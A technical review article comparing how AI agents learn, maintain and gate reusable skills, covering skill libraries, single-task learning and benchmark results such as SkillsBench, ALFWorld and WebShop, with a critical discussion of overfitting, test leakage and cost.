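One reason a larger library did so little harm to Codex is that, with GPT-5, it opened almost none of the available skills, and unread skills can't mislead an agent. When given only the relevant skills, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5 opened 82 percent of them, and Claude Code opened 15 percent. Claude Code's flat results are therefore better evidence that extra skills are harmless, but only for small libraries. The largest library in the benchmark has 13 skills, too few to test whether an agent can search a large collection.

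Practice can teach an agent to open its skills. The most successful method on the business tasks, GEPA, rewrites the agent's instructions based on feedback. It raised Codex's success rate from 18.9 to 24.1 percent. Ke and colleagues then varied which skills the agent could see while it practised, and tested it with the whole library each time.

| Skills available during practice | Tasks solved | Partial-credit score | Time |
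|---|---|---|---|
| Library as it grows | 24.1% | 61.0 | 4.1 hours |
| Only the task's own skills | 23.0% | 63.1 | 2.9 hours |
| Final library from the start | 23.0% | 59.8 | 7.5 hours |

Showing only the relevant skills lowered the success rate by 1.1 points (fewer than two of the 148 test tasks) and raised the partial-credit score by 2.1 points. Neither change is much evidence of a difference in quality, but practice took 29 percent less time. The paper's summary also reports a 3.3 percent loss from adapting to a growing library. That figure matches the partial-credit scores, since 61.0 is 3.3 percent below 63.1, but it does not reflect the success rate, which moved in the opposite direction.

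After practising with only the relevant skills, the GPT-5 agent opened 31 percent of the skills offered in the test, and about two-thirds of those it opened were relevant. By the last stage, GEPA's agent had improved by 14.9 percent on old software tasks, but practising at each new stage lowered its results on that stage's tasks by 4.0 percent. Both are relative changes in success rates that were below 10 percent, so they amount to very few tasks.

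### Duplicates and outdated skills pile up

Adding skills is easy but may not improve an agent's performance. In one of Selm's runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B started with five skills and solved 17.5 percent of the spreadsheet problems that Selm uses to check its updates. The score did not change after Selm added five more skills. In the next round, Selm added two skills and marked down four, and the score rose to 30.0 percent. Because Selm made both changes in the same round, it is unclear which helped. On the final test, the model solved 36.4 percent of problems, compared with 30.0 percent without any skills.

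Selm retires a skill when its utility falls below a threshold or when a model that reviews the trajectories has cast more votes against it than for it. The names of retired skills go on a list called the graveyard, and the system can't add a new skill under any name on the list. Without the graveyard, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 50.4 percent of the spreadsheet problems instead of 56.5 percent. The list only blocks names, though, so the same bad advice could return under a different one.

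A skill's utility changes only when the agent retrieves it. A skill for the annual accounts therefore doesn't lose utility between one January and the next just because it goes unused. But a skill for a template that the company replaced in June also keeps its utility until the agent uses it and the task fails.

*SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) links two skills if one has to come before the other, if a general skill makes a specific one work better, or if both often appear in the same successful trials. A search starts from the general skills and those for the current type of task, then follows the links to related skills and returns up to eight, with prerequisites first. For heating an object in ALFWorld, it could return skills for finding the object, picking it up, heating it and putting it down, in that order.

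The links and the success records also determine when SkillGraph tidies the library:

- It merges two skills if at least 85 percent of the skills linked to either one are linked to both.
- It splits a skill that the agent has used at least 10 times with a success rate between 15 and 40 percent.
- It retires a skill that the agent has used at least 20 times with a success rate below 15 percent.

The merging rule is risky because skills with the same neighbours can do different jobs. Heating and cooling, for example, both come after picking something up and before putting it down. Old links also fade slowly. SkillGraph multiplies the strength of every link by 0.99 at each checkpoint and deletes those below 0.05, so an unused link that starts at 0.2 is deleted after 138 checkpoints.

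SkillGraph trains the model's weights along with the library, as SkillRL does. It outscored SkillRL on ALFWorld (93.1 percent to 89.9) and on WebShop, a simulated online shop (84.4 percent to 72.7). During training on WebShop, its skill graph grew from about 20 skills to 140, but the number in active use levelled off earlier because SkillGraph kept retiring skills that failed.

It is hard to tell how much the links contributed. Li and colleagues list a version "w/o Graph Structure", but its scores are identical to SkillRL's on both benchmarks, so it seems to be SkillRL itself rather than SkillGraph with one part removed. Another version kept the graph but searched without it, and scored only 59.4 percent on ALFWorld. SkillRL, which has no graph, scored 30 points higher, so removing the graph search probably disrupted something else. Switching off updates to the graph lowered the score to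 78.2 percent on ALFWorld and 70.3 percent on WebShop. This is better evidence that maintenance matters, though the updates include adding new skills as well as merging, splitting and retiring old ones.

### A rewrite breaks a working skill

Editing a skill after every task is the quickest way to keep it current, but it can easily make the skill worse. In one of Ke and colleagues' experiments, an agent that revised its skills after single episodes, using its own feedback, solved 12.8 percent of the business tasks, compared with 16.9 percent when its library was empty. Revising after a batch of tasks raised the success rate to 16.2 percent, and adding a teacher's feedback on each batch raised it to 22.1 percent.

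*EVOGUARD* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from each rewrite separately. Each of ALFWorld's six task types had a single skill. After a trial, a writer model read the current skill, the trajectory and the outcome, and rewrote the whole document. *EVOGUARD* then tested the old and new versions on 100 tasks of the same type that the writer never saw.

The basic writer, Qwen3-4B, produced 1,137 rewrites. Half scored higher than the versions they replaced, and 42.2 percent scored lower. A better writer, trained with reinforcement learning, produced 900 rewrites, and 40.0 percent of them still scored lower than the versions they replaced. Wang and colleagues think that a writer with only one trajectory fits the skill too closely to it. After a failed search, for example, it may add a rule about one particular room. This explanation is plausible and fits Trace2Skill's case for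 combining many trajectories, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it. Another possible reason is that a better writer also produces better versions to start from, which leave less to improve.

Chance also explains part of the 40 percent. The agent attempted each private task once with each skill, and at a success rate near 50 percent, a score from 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points. Even if rewriting made no difference, nearly half of the rewrites would score below their parents. Wang and colleagues regard differences of less than 10 points between skills as mostly noise. Among the basic writer's rewrites, 7.7 percent lost at least 10 points and 11.3 percent gained at least 10. The average rewrite therefore changes little, and if an agent accepts every rewrite, the quality of its skill drifts up and down.

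EvoGuard is a gate meant to keep only the improvements. Wang and colleagues took pairs of skills whose private scores differed by at least 10 points and trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to pick the better one. The prompt contains a description of the task type and the two skill texts, labelled A and B, but not the trajectory. It ends just before the letter of the better skill, and EvoGuard compares the model's probabilities for the two letters. A decision takes 24 milliseconds and requires no trials.

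The gate chose correctly 95.0 percent of the time on pairs of skills that were new to it. Its accuracy fell to 86.3 percent when one skill was a rewrite of the other, as in actual use. Before training, the same model did no better than guessing and answered "A" to 72 percent of the prompts. With the two smaller agents, the gate accepted about 43 percent of rewrites, and the skills it kept were about a third shorter than those of an agent that accepted everything.

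The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved when skills start empty and a writer revises them after every task. The labels 4B, 8B and 32B are the sizes of the Qwen3 model that attempts the tasks.

| | No skills | Every rewrite accepted | EvoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B and 8B | 36.7 | 45.5 | 56.5 |
| ALFWorld, 32B | 54.9 | 57.4 | 69.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 10.2 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.1 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
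| WebShop, 4B | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.2 |

The gains are large on ALFWorld but small on WebShop and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small writer can't produce good skills for WebShop, which would leave the gate with few good ones to choose from. The gate also added little to SkillRise, whose model has already learned to revise its own skills. With the gate, its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 86.0 to 86.4 percent in familiar rooms and from 77.9 to 80.1 percent in new ones.

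A gate can also approve a skill that helps one model and harms another. On heating tasks in new rooms, EvoGuard raised the 4B model's success rate from 13.0 to 68.1 percent but lowered the 32B model's from 50.7 to 33.3 percent. The gate could have kept the empty skill for the larger model, but its training scores came from smaller models, which benefited from the skill.

Selm's gate tests revisions more directly. It runs the agent on held-out tasks with the revised library and keeps the revision only if the score improves. Without this check, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 42.5 percent of the spreadsheet problems, slightly less than the 44.3 percent it solved with no skills. But every proposed revision needs its own set of trials. EvoGuard needs trials only once for each benchmark, because each new benchmark needs a new gate. For ALFWorld alone, scoring its 2,037 rewrites on 100 tasks each took more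 than 200,000 trials, enough to test 2,037 revisions directly.

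## Learning one task from a few trials

An agent that learns a single task has no skill library to search or maintain, but it still needs to turn a few trials into something a frozen model can use. *Reflexion* (2023) introduced the method that later work followed. After each attempt, a language model turns the result, which may be only a pass or a fail, into a written summary that the agent reads before trying again. On ALFWorld, the household game, the agent beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of learning. It also gained 20 percent on HotPotQA, which tests reasoning, and up to 11 percent on HumanEval, which tests programming.

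For the travel form, the summary might be "the total was short because I put my rows below the subtotal". This note describes one attempt and helps the same agent retry March's form. Another agent filling in April's form needs a general instruction, perhaps with a script, and some evidence that the instruction works.

### Skills written without trying the task

Skills that models write without any trials have done poorly, and SkillsBench shows some of the reasons. Each of its tasks comes with instructions, data files, a reference solution that proves the task is solvable, and a program that checks whether an attempt passes. Agents attempt the tasks with no skill, with a human-written skill, and with a skill the model wrote itself. As in SkillBuffBench, the human-written skills are not allowed to contain a task's file names, constants or expected outputs.

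The first version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3 to 40.6 percent, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. Five of the combinations also wrote their own skills, which lowered their average pass rate by 1.3 points. The current version (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations on 87 tasks and found nearly the same gain from human-written skills. Self-written skills lowered the pass rate more than before, by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations that used them.

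In one task, agents had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9 percent of the time. With a human-written skill that names the US Geological Survey's standard method and the function calls that carry it out, they passed 68.5 percent of the time.

Self-written skills failed for reasons besides poor content. In the current version, one session is told to write the skill without solving the task, and a new session uses it. Li and colleagues read a small sample of the trajectories. In 10 of the 12 they read from the Codex and Gemini CLI harnesses, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. In Claude Code, where both sessions share a single trial, writing the skill sometimes left too little of the trial to finish the task.

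Some skills were also confidently wrong. In a task that involves working out the mass of a scanned object, the skill stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and converted them. The answer was off by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warns against that very assumption, and one trial with a verifier would have exposed the mistake. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, so the task itself was partly to blame.)

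The clearest success for a self-written skill came from a leak. The model wrote the skill inside the environment where the agent would be tested, so the skill named that web app's faulty components and listed every element the test program checks. Agents with this skill passed a task that they failed with the human-written one, but it would be useless on any other app. A method that learns from a task's own trials has to guard against the same kind of leak.

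### How SkillEvolver works

SkillEvolver, by Zhang and colleagues, has agents try the task before writing anything down. It is itself a skill that an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code can load. Every task comes in two versions, one for training and one hidden until the final test. They have the same structure but different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject. For the travel form, the training version could be Oslo's costs for March and the hidden one Bergen's costs for April.

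SkillEvolver starts by writing four plans for the task that differ in software library, algorithm or interpretation of the instructions. On the travel form, one plan might insert the new rows above the subtotal and another might add them at the bottom. Making the model's output more random would change the wording, but the agents would mostly follow the same plan. SkillEvolver also labels each concrete value in the training data as fixed or variable. For each variable value, such as the name of the month's folder, at least one plan must read it from the input instead of copying it.

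Four fresh agents then attempt the training version, each with one of the plans. SkillEvolver compares the trials that passed with those that failed and looks for information that only the successful agents had. If only the agent that inserted rows above the subtotal passes, the comparison suggests that the position of the rows matters. Four agents with the same plan would probably all pass or all fail, so comparing them would reveal much less.

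SkillEvolver uses this comparison to write the first version of the skill, including any reusable code from the successful trials. It leaves out information a model probably already has. In later rounds, it edits only the part of the skill that caused a failure, to avoid disturbing instructions that already work.

A separate session then audits the skill. It sees the skill, the training task and the trajectories, but not the hidden version or the reasoning of the agent that wrote the skill. Most of its nine checks look for content tied to the training instance:

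- text of four or more characters that matches a training file name, field or value
- scripts that rely on a fixed column or sheet without looking it up first
- firm rules with no support in the trajectories
- scripts of more than 400 lines, which are likely to be complete solutions

Other checks look for skills that agents won't use properly. One fails a skill if its main script comes after pages of background. Another fails a skill if no agent ran its main script and most of the trials failed. Whatever fails the audit is repaired next.

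In the second round, four new agents attempt the training version with the skill installed, following four new plans aimed at the skill's weak points. SkillEvolver then looks for places where the skill misled them or left something out. In a household planning task, the first version of the skill had correct instructions, but its description didn't prompt agents to open it, and every test trial failed. SkillEvolver rewrote only the description, and agents then opened the skill and passed in all five trials. The new description mentions the benchmark task by name, which makes the skill easier to find than it would be from an ordinary request.

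At the end, SkillEvolver picks one of the versions that passed the audit, based on its success in training, its cost and how likely it seems to generalise. Five more agents then use it to attempt the hidden version of the task. Learning a task takes eight trials in total, and scoring the result takes another five.

### Results on 83 tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested SkillEvolver on 83 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

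| Skill | Average pass rate | Cost of writing it, per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | none |
| Written in one call, without trials | 32.0% | not given |
| Anthropic's skill-creator, adapted to run without people | 33.9% | $6.97 |
| Human-written | 43.6% | not given |
| SkillEvolver, one round | 48.2% | $3.64 |
| SkillEvolver, two rounds | 56.9% | $3.92 |

The adapted skill-creator also tries its drafts on the training version, but it has models judge the results instead of running the task's test program. That may be one reason it gained so little.

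After two rounds, SkillEvolver's skills beat the human-written ones on 24 tasks, tied on 38 and lost on 21. Since they won only slightly more often than they lost, the 13-point lead must come from large gains on a few tasks. Many of these are among the 23 tasks that agents never solved either without a skill or with the human-written one. SkillEvolver's skills passed about 40 percent of the time on those 23 tasks. Selecting tasks on which human-written skills scored zero favors SkillEvolver, since it cannot score lower.

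The breakdown by domain is hard to trust. In software engineering, the pass rate was 35.0 percent without a skill, 18.0 percent after one round and 50.4 percent after two. But the domain figures cover only the tasks with measured runs. Weighted by the number of tasks in each domain, they average about 41 percent after one round and 64 percent after two, whereas the overall results are 48.2 and 56.9 percent. The 35.0 and 18.0 percent may therefore come from different sets of tasks, which could explain some or all of the drop.

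A larger reservation is how much information SkillEvolver gets during training. If the trials don't answer a question, it may read the training version's test program, and then the reference solution if the question remains. Knowing what the training test checks is an advantage because the hidden version's test has the same format, although reading training answers is normal in machine learning and SkillEvolver cannot access the hidden version. Someone with a new office task seldom has a test program, a worked solution and a second version of the task to practise on. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method without these resources.

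They also ran the full benchmark with only one model, plus spot checks with GPT in Codex, and stopped at two rounds to save money. The second round reportedly adds only $0.28 per task, which is surprisingly little for four more trials of about 280,000 tokens each.

A smaller experiment used tasks graded by a score instead of pass or fail. In three tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, agents had to speed up the code that runs a neural network on a graphics processor.

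| Network | No skill | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNarrowMLP | 1.03× | 0.99× | 1.09× |
| ShuffleNet | 1.12× | 1.44× | 1.22× |
| GRU | 1.33× | 2.19× | 2.23× |

The average speed-up rose from 1.16 to 1.51, but GRU accounts for about 85 percent of that improvement. On ShuffleNet, the second round erased most of the first round's gain. No other method of writing skills was tested on these tasks, so the results show only that the approach can work when the feedback is a number.

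### When every trial uses the same instance

SkillEvolver's worst failure was on a task about filling in court forms. Agents passed all four trials without a skill but failed all five with SkillEvolver's skill. The training version used a medical intake form, from which SkillEvolver derived the rule that an agent should fill in only the fields mentioned in the description and leave the rest empty. The hidden version used a California small-claims form, on which some boxes must be ticked "no" when the description doesn't mention the topic. The agents still passed 43 of the 47 checks, and failed the other four because of this rule.

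This is overfitting to a single instance. The second round made it worse because the new trials used the same medical form and seemed to confirm the rule, which only a different form could have contradicted. The audit could not have caught the problem because the rule contains no names or values from the training form and the trajectories support it.

Repeating trials on one instance averages out chance variation between attempts but doesn't show how instances differ. Suppose a rule holds for 70 percent of instances, including the training instance. Every trial on that instance will support the rule, whether the agent runs eight or 80. If the agent instead tries four instances chosen at random, the chance that at least one contradicts the rule is 76 percent (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>). The programs that García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled from a single trajectory had the same weakness.

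SkillEvolver's labels for fixed and variable values partly substitute for more instances. The model can infer that folder names change from month to month, so it can mark the name as variable after seeing only one. This works for things the model can guess, but it didn't help with the court form, where the model would have had to infer that a sensible habit for medical forms is wrong for legal ones.

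A single instance also makes comparisons between trials less reliable, because the most visible difference between a success and the failures may not be the only one that matters. In a slide-formatting task, one of the four training trials passed. The three failed trials all lacked automatic numbering, so SkillEvolver wrote a detailed skill about numbering. The successful agent had also centred the text, a detail on line 634 of a 926-line log. The skill omitted this, and all the hidden trials failed as a result.

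However, spreading trials over more instances leaves fewer attempts at each, and a single attempt is weak evidence. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) ran every task three times. On a spreadsheet benchmark, 7 to 21 percent of tasks passed on some attempts and failed on others, as did 16 to 53 percent of a set of banking tasks. With a single attempt, each of these tasks would look like a clear pass or a clear failure, and a system might rewrite a skill that had failed only by chance. For someone with eight trials and several months of travel forms, two attempts at each of four forms would be a reasonable compromise.

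### Testing each repair on many cases

*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) treats overfitting as the main problem in revising skills. In its method, one agent uses the current skill to attempt a batch of cases with known answers. A second agent then traces each failure to the first step that departed from the skill's intended procedure. This second agent groups failures that share a cause, so that one edit can fix the whole group, and sets aside failures caused by the model's limits.

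SkillBoost then writes four alternative repairs for the same diagnosis. A cautious repair changes only what the failures confirm, while a bolder one also covers similar cases the agent hasn't met. SkillBoost tests all four on the failed cases, then the best two on the whole batch. It accepts a repair only if the repair fixes more cases than it breaks and breaks fewer than a set limit. In one run on spreadsheets, a repair that expanded a rule from 87 lines to 150 fixed 20 cases but broke 23, so SkillBoost rejected it.

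Lin and colleagues measured overfitting as the difference between a skill's score on the training cases and its score on new ones, for five models on four benchmarks. On average, skills from Trace2Skill, which merges lessons from many trajectories, scored 9.5 points lower on the new cases. The drop was 7.8 points for SkillOpt, which improves skills through repeated edits, and 0.1 points for SkillBoost. SkillBoost's skills also scored highest on the new cases. With Claude Opus 4.6, they raised the pass rate on spreadsheets from 50.0 percent without a skill to 82.5 percent.

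Without the acceptance test, scores fell by 3 to 13 points in six comparisons. The size of the effect is uncertain because two of the scores with the test are well below those in the paper's main results. The test uses the same batch that prompted the repairs, so it cannot directly detect a rule that is wrong for new cases. It can detect a rule that suits some cases in the batch and harms others, which is often a sign that the rule is also wrong for new cases.

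SkillBoost loses that protection when the batch contains only one case. On the medical form alone, the rule about empty fields would have broken nothing, and SkillBoost would have accepted it. If the batch had also contained a court form, the rule would have failed there. SkillBoost therefore suits single-task learning only when several instances of the task are available, as when a company has kept last year's travel forms, and not when someone has a one-off request.

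### Why 71.1 percent doesn't beat 56.9

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its competing system, earlier called EvoSkills, reaches a pass rate of 71.1 percent on SkillsBench with the same model and harness as SkillEvolver. The system is designed for tasks whose real tests the agent is not allowed to see. One session writes a skill and uses it to attempt the task. A separate session, which sees the output but not the skill, writes its own tests and explains any failures. Once the output passes these tests, the real test program checks a fresh attempt and returns only a pass or a fail. If that attempt fails, the second session has to write stricter tests. The system can use the real tests up to five times.

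In one task, the agent had to find the orbital period of a planet from the brightness of its star. Its output passed all 15 substitute tests, which allowed an error of 1 percent, but failed the real test program, which required five correct decimal places. After a second failure, the agent stopped adjusting its search method and switched to a more accurate one, whose output passed.

The substitute tests matter because a bare pass or fail is so uninformative. CoEvoSkills also gives the agent background documents for each task, and these alone raised the pass rate from 30.6 to 42.4 percent. When the agent revised its skills using only the real pass or fail results, it reached 41.1 percent, no better than with the documents alone. Each figure comes from a single run, but Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *VISE*, found much the same. They tried four methods of revising skills with different kinds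 of feedback on two benchmarks, using GPT-5.5. The averages over the four methods are:

| Feedback used to revise the skill | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Skill not revised | 39.5% |
| No result from the verifier | 39.8% |
| Pass or fail | 40.3% |
| Report of which tests failed | 44.7% |
| Comparison with the source code of the skill's scripts | 51.2% |

The last row, which covers slightly fewer tasks, is for the paper's own method, VISE. VISE needs no verifier; it reads the skill's scripts to see what inputs they need and what they return, then corrects the written instructions to match. The result suggests that when nobody can supply a test program, some of the missing information may already be in the code.

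CoEvoSkills' 71.1 percent and SkillEvolver's 56.9 percent come from different kinds of test.

| | SkillEvolver | CoEvoSkills |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 83 | 85 |
| Skill learned on | a separate training version | the same task that scores it |
| Help during learning | tests and solution of the training version | background documents, and up to five results from the scoring tests |
| No skill | 29.9% | 30.6% |
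| Human-written skill | 43.6% | 53.5% |
| Learned skill | 56.9% | 71.1% |

The most important difference is that CoEvoSkills learns and is scored on the same instance. It can keep revising a skill until the real tests pass, and the scoring doesn't penalize a skill that fits only that instance. By the end of learning, 75 of the 85 tasks (88 percent) had passed the real tests. Fresh agents then passed only 71.1 percent of the time with the finished skills, so some of the passes during learning were probably luck. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also gave skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 to six other models, which gained 35 to 44 points. This shows that other models can use the skills, but not that the skills work on new instances, because the tasks were the same.

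The human-written skills score ten points higher in the CoEvoSkills paper than in the SkillEvolver paper, although both used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Something other than the learning method must therefore differ between the two experiments. Changes to the benchmark may partly explain the gap. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), only 79 of the 86 tasks in one earlier version remain in the current set of 87, and some of those have new instructions, skills or environments.

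Liu and colleagues ran both systems themselves and got the opposite ranking. They then changed the tasks, for example by renaming fields, replacing the data or altering requirements that depend on each other, and tested the old skills without revising them further. Their scores are average rewards out of 100, which include partial credit.

| Method | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
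| No skill | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| CoEvoSkills | 49.4 | 36.6 |
| SkillEvolver | 62.8 | 53.8 |
| Self-Refine | 60.5 | 58.6 |

On the changed tasks, agents did worse with CoEvoSkills' skills than with no skills, as would happen if the skills had overfit to the original instance. SkillEvolver's skills lost nine points but still helped. In this experiment, SkillEvolver also learned on the same tasks it was tested on, so its score of 62.8 can't be compared with the 56.9 in its own paper. Self-Refine, a much simpler method in which a model revises its own skill, came within about two points of SkillEvolver on the original tasks and did better than it on the changed ones.

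## Choosing between a library and single-task learning, and combining them

Zhang and colleagues did not compare SkillEvolver with methods that pool experience, because on a benchmark of single tasks this "would not be fair in either direction". This is a reasonable objection for SkillsBench. Trace2Skill would learn from 25 times as many trials as SkillEvolver, while only SkillEvolver would practise on another version of the task that will be scored. SkillsBench's tasks also range from flood statistics to court forms, so a pooling method would find few shared lessons to learn. But these problems come from the benchmark and the trial budget, and a different experiment could avoid them.

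### A fair comparison

The experiment would give each method the same total number of trials and test it on the same later tasks. With 40 earlier tasks, 40 later ones and a budget of 160 trials, it could look like this:

| Method | Trials on each earlier task | Trials on each later task |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-task pooling | 4 | 0 |
| Single-task learning | 0 | 4 |
| Combination | 2 | 2 |

Researchers would score all three on new instances of the later tasks, so a skill that fits only its practice instance would fail. They would also need to vary the number of later tasks. With 10 tasks, single-task learning could use 16 trials on each, but with 160 tasks, only one. Building the library would take the same number of trials in both cases.

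One useful control is an agent that writes no skills but gets the same amount of computation for extra attempts. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, which store lemmas or Python functions. Both had been reported to improve accuracy, but they hardly ever reused what they stored. Most of the gain seemed to come from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found that LEGO-Prover did no better than ordinary prompting with the same computing budget.

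The other control is an empty skill, which *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested on four tasks. The agent's average score rose by 4.1 points with a skill it had written itself and by 19.8 points with an empty one. Each version ran only once, so chance may explain much of these results, but they show that a score can rise without any useful content in the skill.

Researchers should group later tasks in advance by how similar they are to the earlier ones, and report results separately for each group. A later task might be a new version of an old one, the same workflow on a different subject, a different job in the same software, or unrelated. A single average would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind were included. Researchers should also count all the resources spent from the first trial to the last use, including those spent on retrieval and maintenance.

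SkillRise's main experiment meets some of these conditions. Lu and colleagues compared SkillRise, which trains an agent on three related tasks, with LaMer, which trains an agent to improve over three attempts at the same task. Both used 384 trials per update and the same 128 test tasks in each environment. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

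| | LaMer, first | SkillRise, first | LaMer, within three | SkillRise, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 76.7 | 85.9 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| WebShop | 74.2 | 84.4 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| ScienceWorld | 41.4 | 54.6 | 46.8 | 61.0 |

Training across tasks led by 9 to 13 points on the first attempt. With three attempts, the lead shrank to one or two tasks on ALFWorld and WebShop, but not on ScienceWorld. Both methods change the model's weights, so the comparison is more between ways of training than ways of writing skills. It also doesn't vary how similar the tasks are.

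### The deciding conditions

A library is the better choice when related tasks come up often. In *FlowEvo* (2026), an agent worked through 134 household tasks of six types. It could run a stored skill directly in 101 of them, and succeeded in 99 of those. It used about 9,300 tokens per task, compared with roughly 30,000 or more for the other methods. If the same task keeps coming back, a skill written for that task alone is enough. If a task will never recur, the agent may as well do it without learning a reusable skill.

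The case for pooling gets stronger the more the new task resembles the old ones, although a loose match can be enough when the new task allows only a few trials. The tasks have to be similar in the steps where the agent fails. Li finds that a library focused on a narrow range of tasks often beats a comprehensive one, even when the larger library contains everything in the smaller one.

The number of trials the new task allows also matters. An agent that gets no trials has to rely on the library, but one that gets a few may need it less, since SkillRise's shrinking lead suggests that retries can replace some of the experience from other tasks.

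Those trials are useful only if the agent can repeat the task safely and find out whether it succeeded. SkillEvolver has a test program and a separate practice version, but an agent that has just emailed a customer has neither. A library has an advantage here because the agent can use skills that come from tasks with tests on tasks without them.

An existing library suits an urgent request better, because learning a task takes time. SkillEvolver's trials took about three and a half minutes each, so its two rounds take at least seven minutes even with four trials running at once, plus the time to compare the trials, write the skill and audit it. On RoboSkill's robot arm, eight trials of an easy task would take over two and a half hours. When the first answer can't wait, the agent can deliver it and learn the task afterwards, in time for next month's form.

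Finally, someone has to maintain a library. If nobody retires outdated skills or checks revisions, separate skills for single tasks may be safer, because whoever is responsible for the travel form can replace its skill when the form changes. Maintenance matters less for small collections, as EvoHarnessBench found little harm from libraries of up to 13 skills. SkillEvolver doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because Zhang and colleagues leave open how to organise many single-task skills once they accumulate.

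### When a skill pays for itself

SkillEvolver's figures allow a rough break-even calculation. The first four trials used an average of 299,300 tokens each and the next four used 281,400, for a total of 2.32 million. Later runs used 341,900 tokens with the finished skill and 423,900 without one, so the skill saved 82,000 tokens per run. If only tokens count, it repays its trials after about 28 runs:

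2,322,800 / 82,000 ≈ 28

For one office that fills in the form every month, this takes more than two years. For ten offices, it takes about three months.

The saving of 82,000 is uncertain. The runs without a skill used the training versions of the tasks and the runs with one used the hidden versions, so the tasks themselves may explain part of the difference. The first four trials also used the training versions without a learned skill, and they averaged only 299,300 tokens. Compared with that figure, the finished skill saves nothing. (Those agents did have a written plan, which may have shortened their work.)

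The calculation also leaves out the tokens that SkillEvolver uses to compare trials, write the skill and audit it. *Evolve Where It Matters* reports a full breakdown of token use for SkillPlumber, another system that revises skills. Running the tasks took 45 to 50 percent of its tokens, and most of the rest went to an agent that investigated failures. If SkillEvolver used tokens in the same proportions, it would need about 60 runs to break even.

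Counting successes has the opposite effect. *Librarian Agents* (2026), a study of agents that organise documents for later questions, divides the cost of each use by accuracy. Applied to skills, the formula is:

tokens per success = (learning tokens / number of runs + tokens per run) / success rate

SkillEvolver raised the success rate from 29.9 to 56.9 percent. Counting failed runs, each success therefore takes about 1.42 million tokens without the skill and about 0.60 million with it, plus a share of the tokens used for learning. On this measure, the skill saves as many tokens as the eight trials used after about five runs. If the trials account for only half the tokens used for learning, recovering the full amount takes about ten runs.

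These are averages over very different tasks. Agents already solved 20 of the 83 tasks nearly every time without a skill, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run SkillEvolver on those. The formula also includes only wasted tokens as the loss from a failure, but a wrong total that goes unnoticed could cost the company far more.

Other studies disagree about whether skills save tokens. In *SkillLearnBench*, all four methods of generating skills reduced the tokens needed to solve tasks. But in *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), agents used 593,000 tokens per case with the study's own skills and 489,000 without any, so the tokens spent on learning could never be recovered. Peng and colleagues calculated break-even points for 12 tasks and found that the skills never saved enough tokens or money to offset what was spent creating them. The skills did save time after 9 uses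 if the agent wrote them after a first run, or after 14 if it wrote them beforehand, but scores were slightly lower. The benefit of a skill therefore often has to come from a higher success rate.

### One attempt and one piece of feedback

Many office tasks allow only one attempt. For example, someone asks for a report, says what is wrong with it and moves on. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAL, a testbed for this situation. DEAL has two streams of tasks: 1,800 AI research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, and 2,000 office tasks. The agent does each task once and gets one score and one comment from a model that plays the user and has a hidden list of criteria.

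SkillEvolver couldn't work here, where the agent attempts each task only once, because it needs several scored trials of the same task. The agent can use what it learns from feedback only on later tasks, so it has to pool experience across tasks. However, a single poor attempt may show what went wrong without showing a better way to do the task.

Tan and colleagues' method, Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), restores a saved copy of the starting files after the agent delivers its result, then has the agent attempt the task seven more times. The user never sees these attempts. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback and the first attempt into a list of criteria, then uses it to score the seven new attempts. An update based on GRPO makes the better attempts more likely in future.

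The next table shows results for Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open-weight model. The gains are relative to the same model without learning. The other columns show average scores out of 100 on 200 new tasks of each kind.

| Method | Research, gain during use | Research, new tasks | Office, gain during use | Office, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill, which writes skills | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
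| CASCADE, which retrieves past successes | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++, which trains on the single attempt | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

SRE took about a third more time than REINFORCE++ on the research tasks. Its score on new research tasks depended heavily on the number of private attempts. With three attempts instead of seven it scored 33.9, and with five it scored 36.5, both slightly below REINFORCE++. When the criteria came from the task description without the user's feedback, SRE scored 37.4.

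Stored skills did poorly partly because small models hardly ever read them. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B read its skills less than 1 percent of the time, even when a stronger model had written them. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, read its skills 80 percent of the time, and it scored 87.5 on research tasks with them, compared with 81.1 without. A written library can therefore work with a single piece of feedback per task if the model reads it.

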